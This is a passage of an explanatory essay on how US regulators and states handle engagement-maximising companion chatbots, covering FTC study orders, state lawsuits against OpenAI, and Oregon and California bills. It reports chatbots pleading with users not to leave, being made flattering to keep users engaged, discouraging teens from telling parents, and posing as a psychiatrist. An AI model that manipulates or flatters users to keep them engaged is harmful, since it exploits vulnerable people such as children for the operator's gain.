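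The draft that regulators published in December 2025 addressed the good-night example more directly. It told operators of companions to provide an easy way out and to stop the service promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing certain words. It also barred operators from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Under that wording, sending the pleading reply to either the man or the girl would be unlawful, and an operator that trained its chatbot to produce such replies would commit a second violation.

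### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The agency asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children, and what they do with conversations.

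That question is about the operator's motive, which nobody can see from a conversation. A company that answered honestly would reveal, for example, whether it rewards staff for increasing return visits. But the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they don't accuse anyone or require changes to any product. A similar study of social media and video services took almost four years to produce a report.

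### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by endangering children and misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June.

The states allege that ChatGPT's replies have given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends the same things, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

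According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) quotes prosecutors describing a "reckless pursuit of profit". The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

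OpenAI answers that it already protects younger users with parental controls, break reminders and a more restricted version of the model. It says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also wants rules that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

The averages are reasonable evidence against the suggestion that ChatGPT absorbs most teenagers, but they are little help in understanding the few who confide in it for hours. The public evidence on OpenAI's motive is mixed. Its flattering update of April 2025 scored well on return visits before release, but the company withdrew it within days and says it does not optimise for time spent. The lawsuits could force OpenAI to produce internal records that would settle the question of motive.

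States can also use other laws. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI over a chatbot that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. The case concerns who may practise medicine and does not depend on the operator's revenue.

### Outputs and incentives

A rule on outputs limits what a chatbot may write or display, while a rule on incentives changes what the operator gains from a user's behaviour or what it may do to encourage that behaviour. Critics object that nearly all current laws regulate outputs and the handling of crises, and leave operators free to profit from users' attachment.

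In 2025 a California State Assembly committee considered a version of SB 243 that would have required operators to take reasonable steps, for users of every age, to stop chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill. The final law contains no such clause, but the committee's analysis does not show why legislators dropped it.

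Banning particular outputs also doesn't change the training that produced them. If the law bans replies that make users feel guilty for leaving, but an operator still selects replies by whether users stay, the operator will end up favouring whichever permitted reply works next best. The travel-booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained switched tactics in much the same way. Output rules can also be challenged as limits on speech, a risk Gluck raises about Oregon's rules for minors.

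Still, the critics overlook some exceptions. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* bars operators from using rewards or affirmations to reinforce a minor's behaviour or keep her talking for as long as possible. This rule depends on the operator's purpose, so records of its A/B tests could become evidence. Adam's Law goes further and caps a child's use at two hours a day, so operators can't gain from a third hour. It also bars them from selling what a child confides or using it to target ads, though they may show ads related to products she mentions. They may use her personal information only where necessary for purposes such as running the service or keeping it safe. An operator that wanted to train a reward model on her goodbyes would have to argue that this was necessary for such a purpose.

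Such rules are rare for adults. One example is Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which restricts the sale of what users write and bans using it to choose which ads they see. The law covers only chatbots that people would reasonably take for a source of therapy.

Operators and their lawyers can reply that liability changes incentives too. The law firm Baker Botts argues in *Oregon SB 1546* that once any user can sue for a fixed sum, an operator has to "prevent or pay". The figures in the advertising example support this. A pleading farewell earned about a third of a cent (0.7 more messages at half a cent each). At $1,000 per violation, an operator loses money on these farewells if more than one in about 286,000 leads to a payment.

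Large cases can also change a product. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. Levy notes that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A company that has had to give up a profitable tactic has good reason to want its rivals bound as well, which may also help explain why OpenAI supports industry-wide rules.

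So the reply is right where a law clearly covers the conduct and someone can prove it. A law clearly covers the chatbot's pleading message to the girl, and the chat log will show it. Retention training mostly doesn't meet both conditions, because it typically produces a friendly question at bedtime that looks harmless on its own. An operator can also avoid liability without changing its commercial incentive, by excluding minors or making its filters more sensitive.

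Liability adds little for the man so far. No state law in the table penalizes an operator for pleading with him if it has established that he is an adult, and whoever brings a case under general consumer law would have to show that the reply was unfair or deceptive. A fiduciary duty would change that, because he or a regulator could challenge the operator's reason for choosing the reply. Short of that, legislators could extend Oregon's rule on the operator's purpose to cover adults. He could then still talk all night, but the operator could not design rewards to keep him there.
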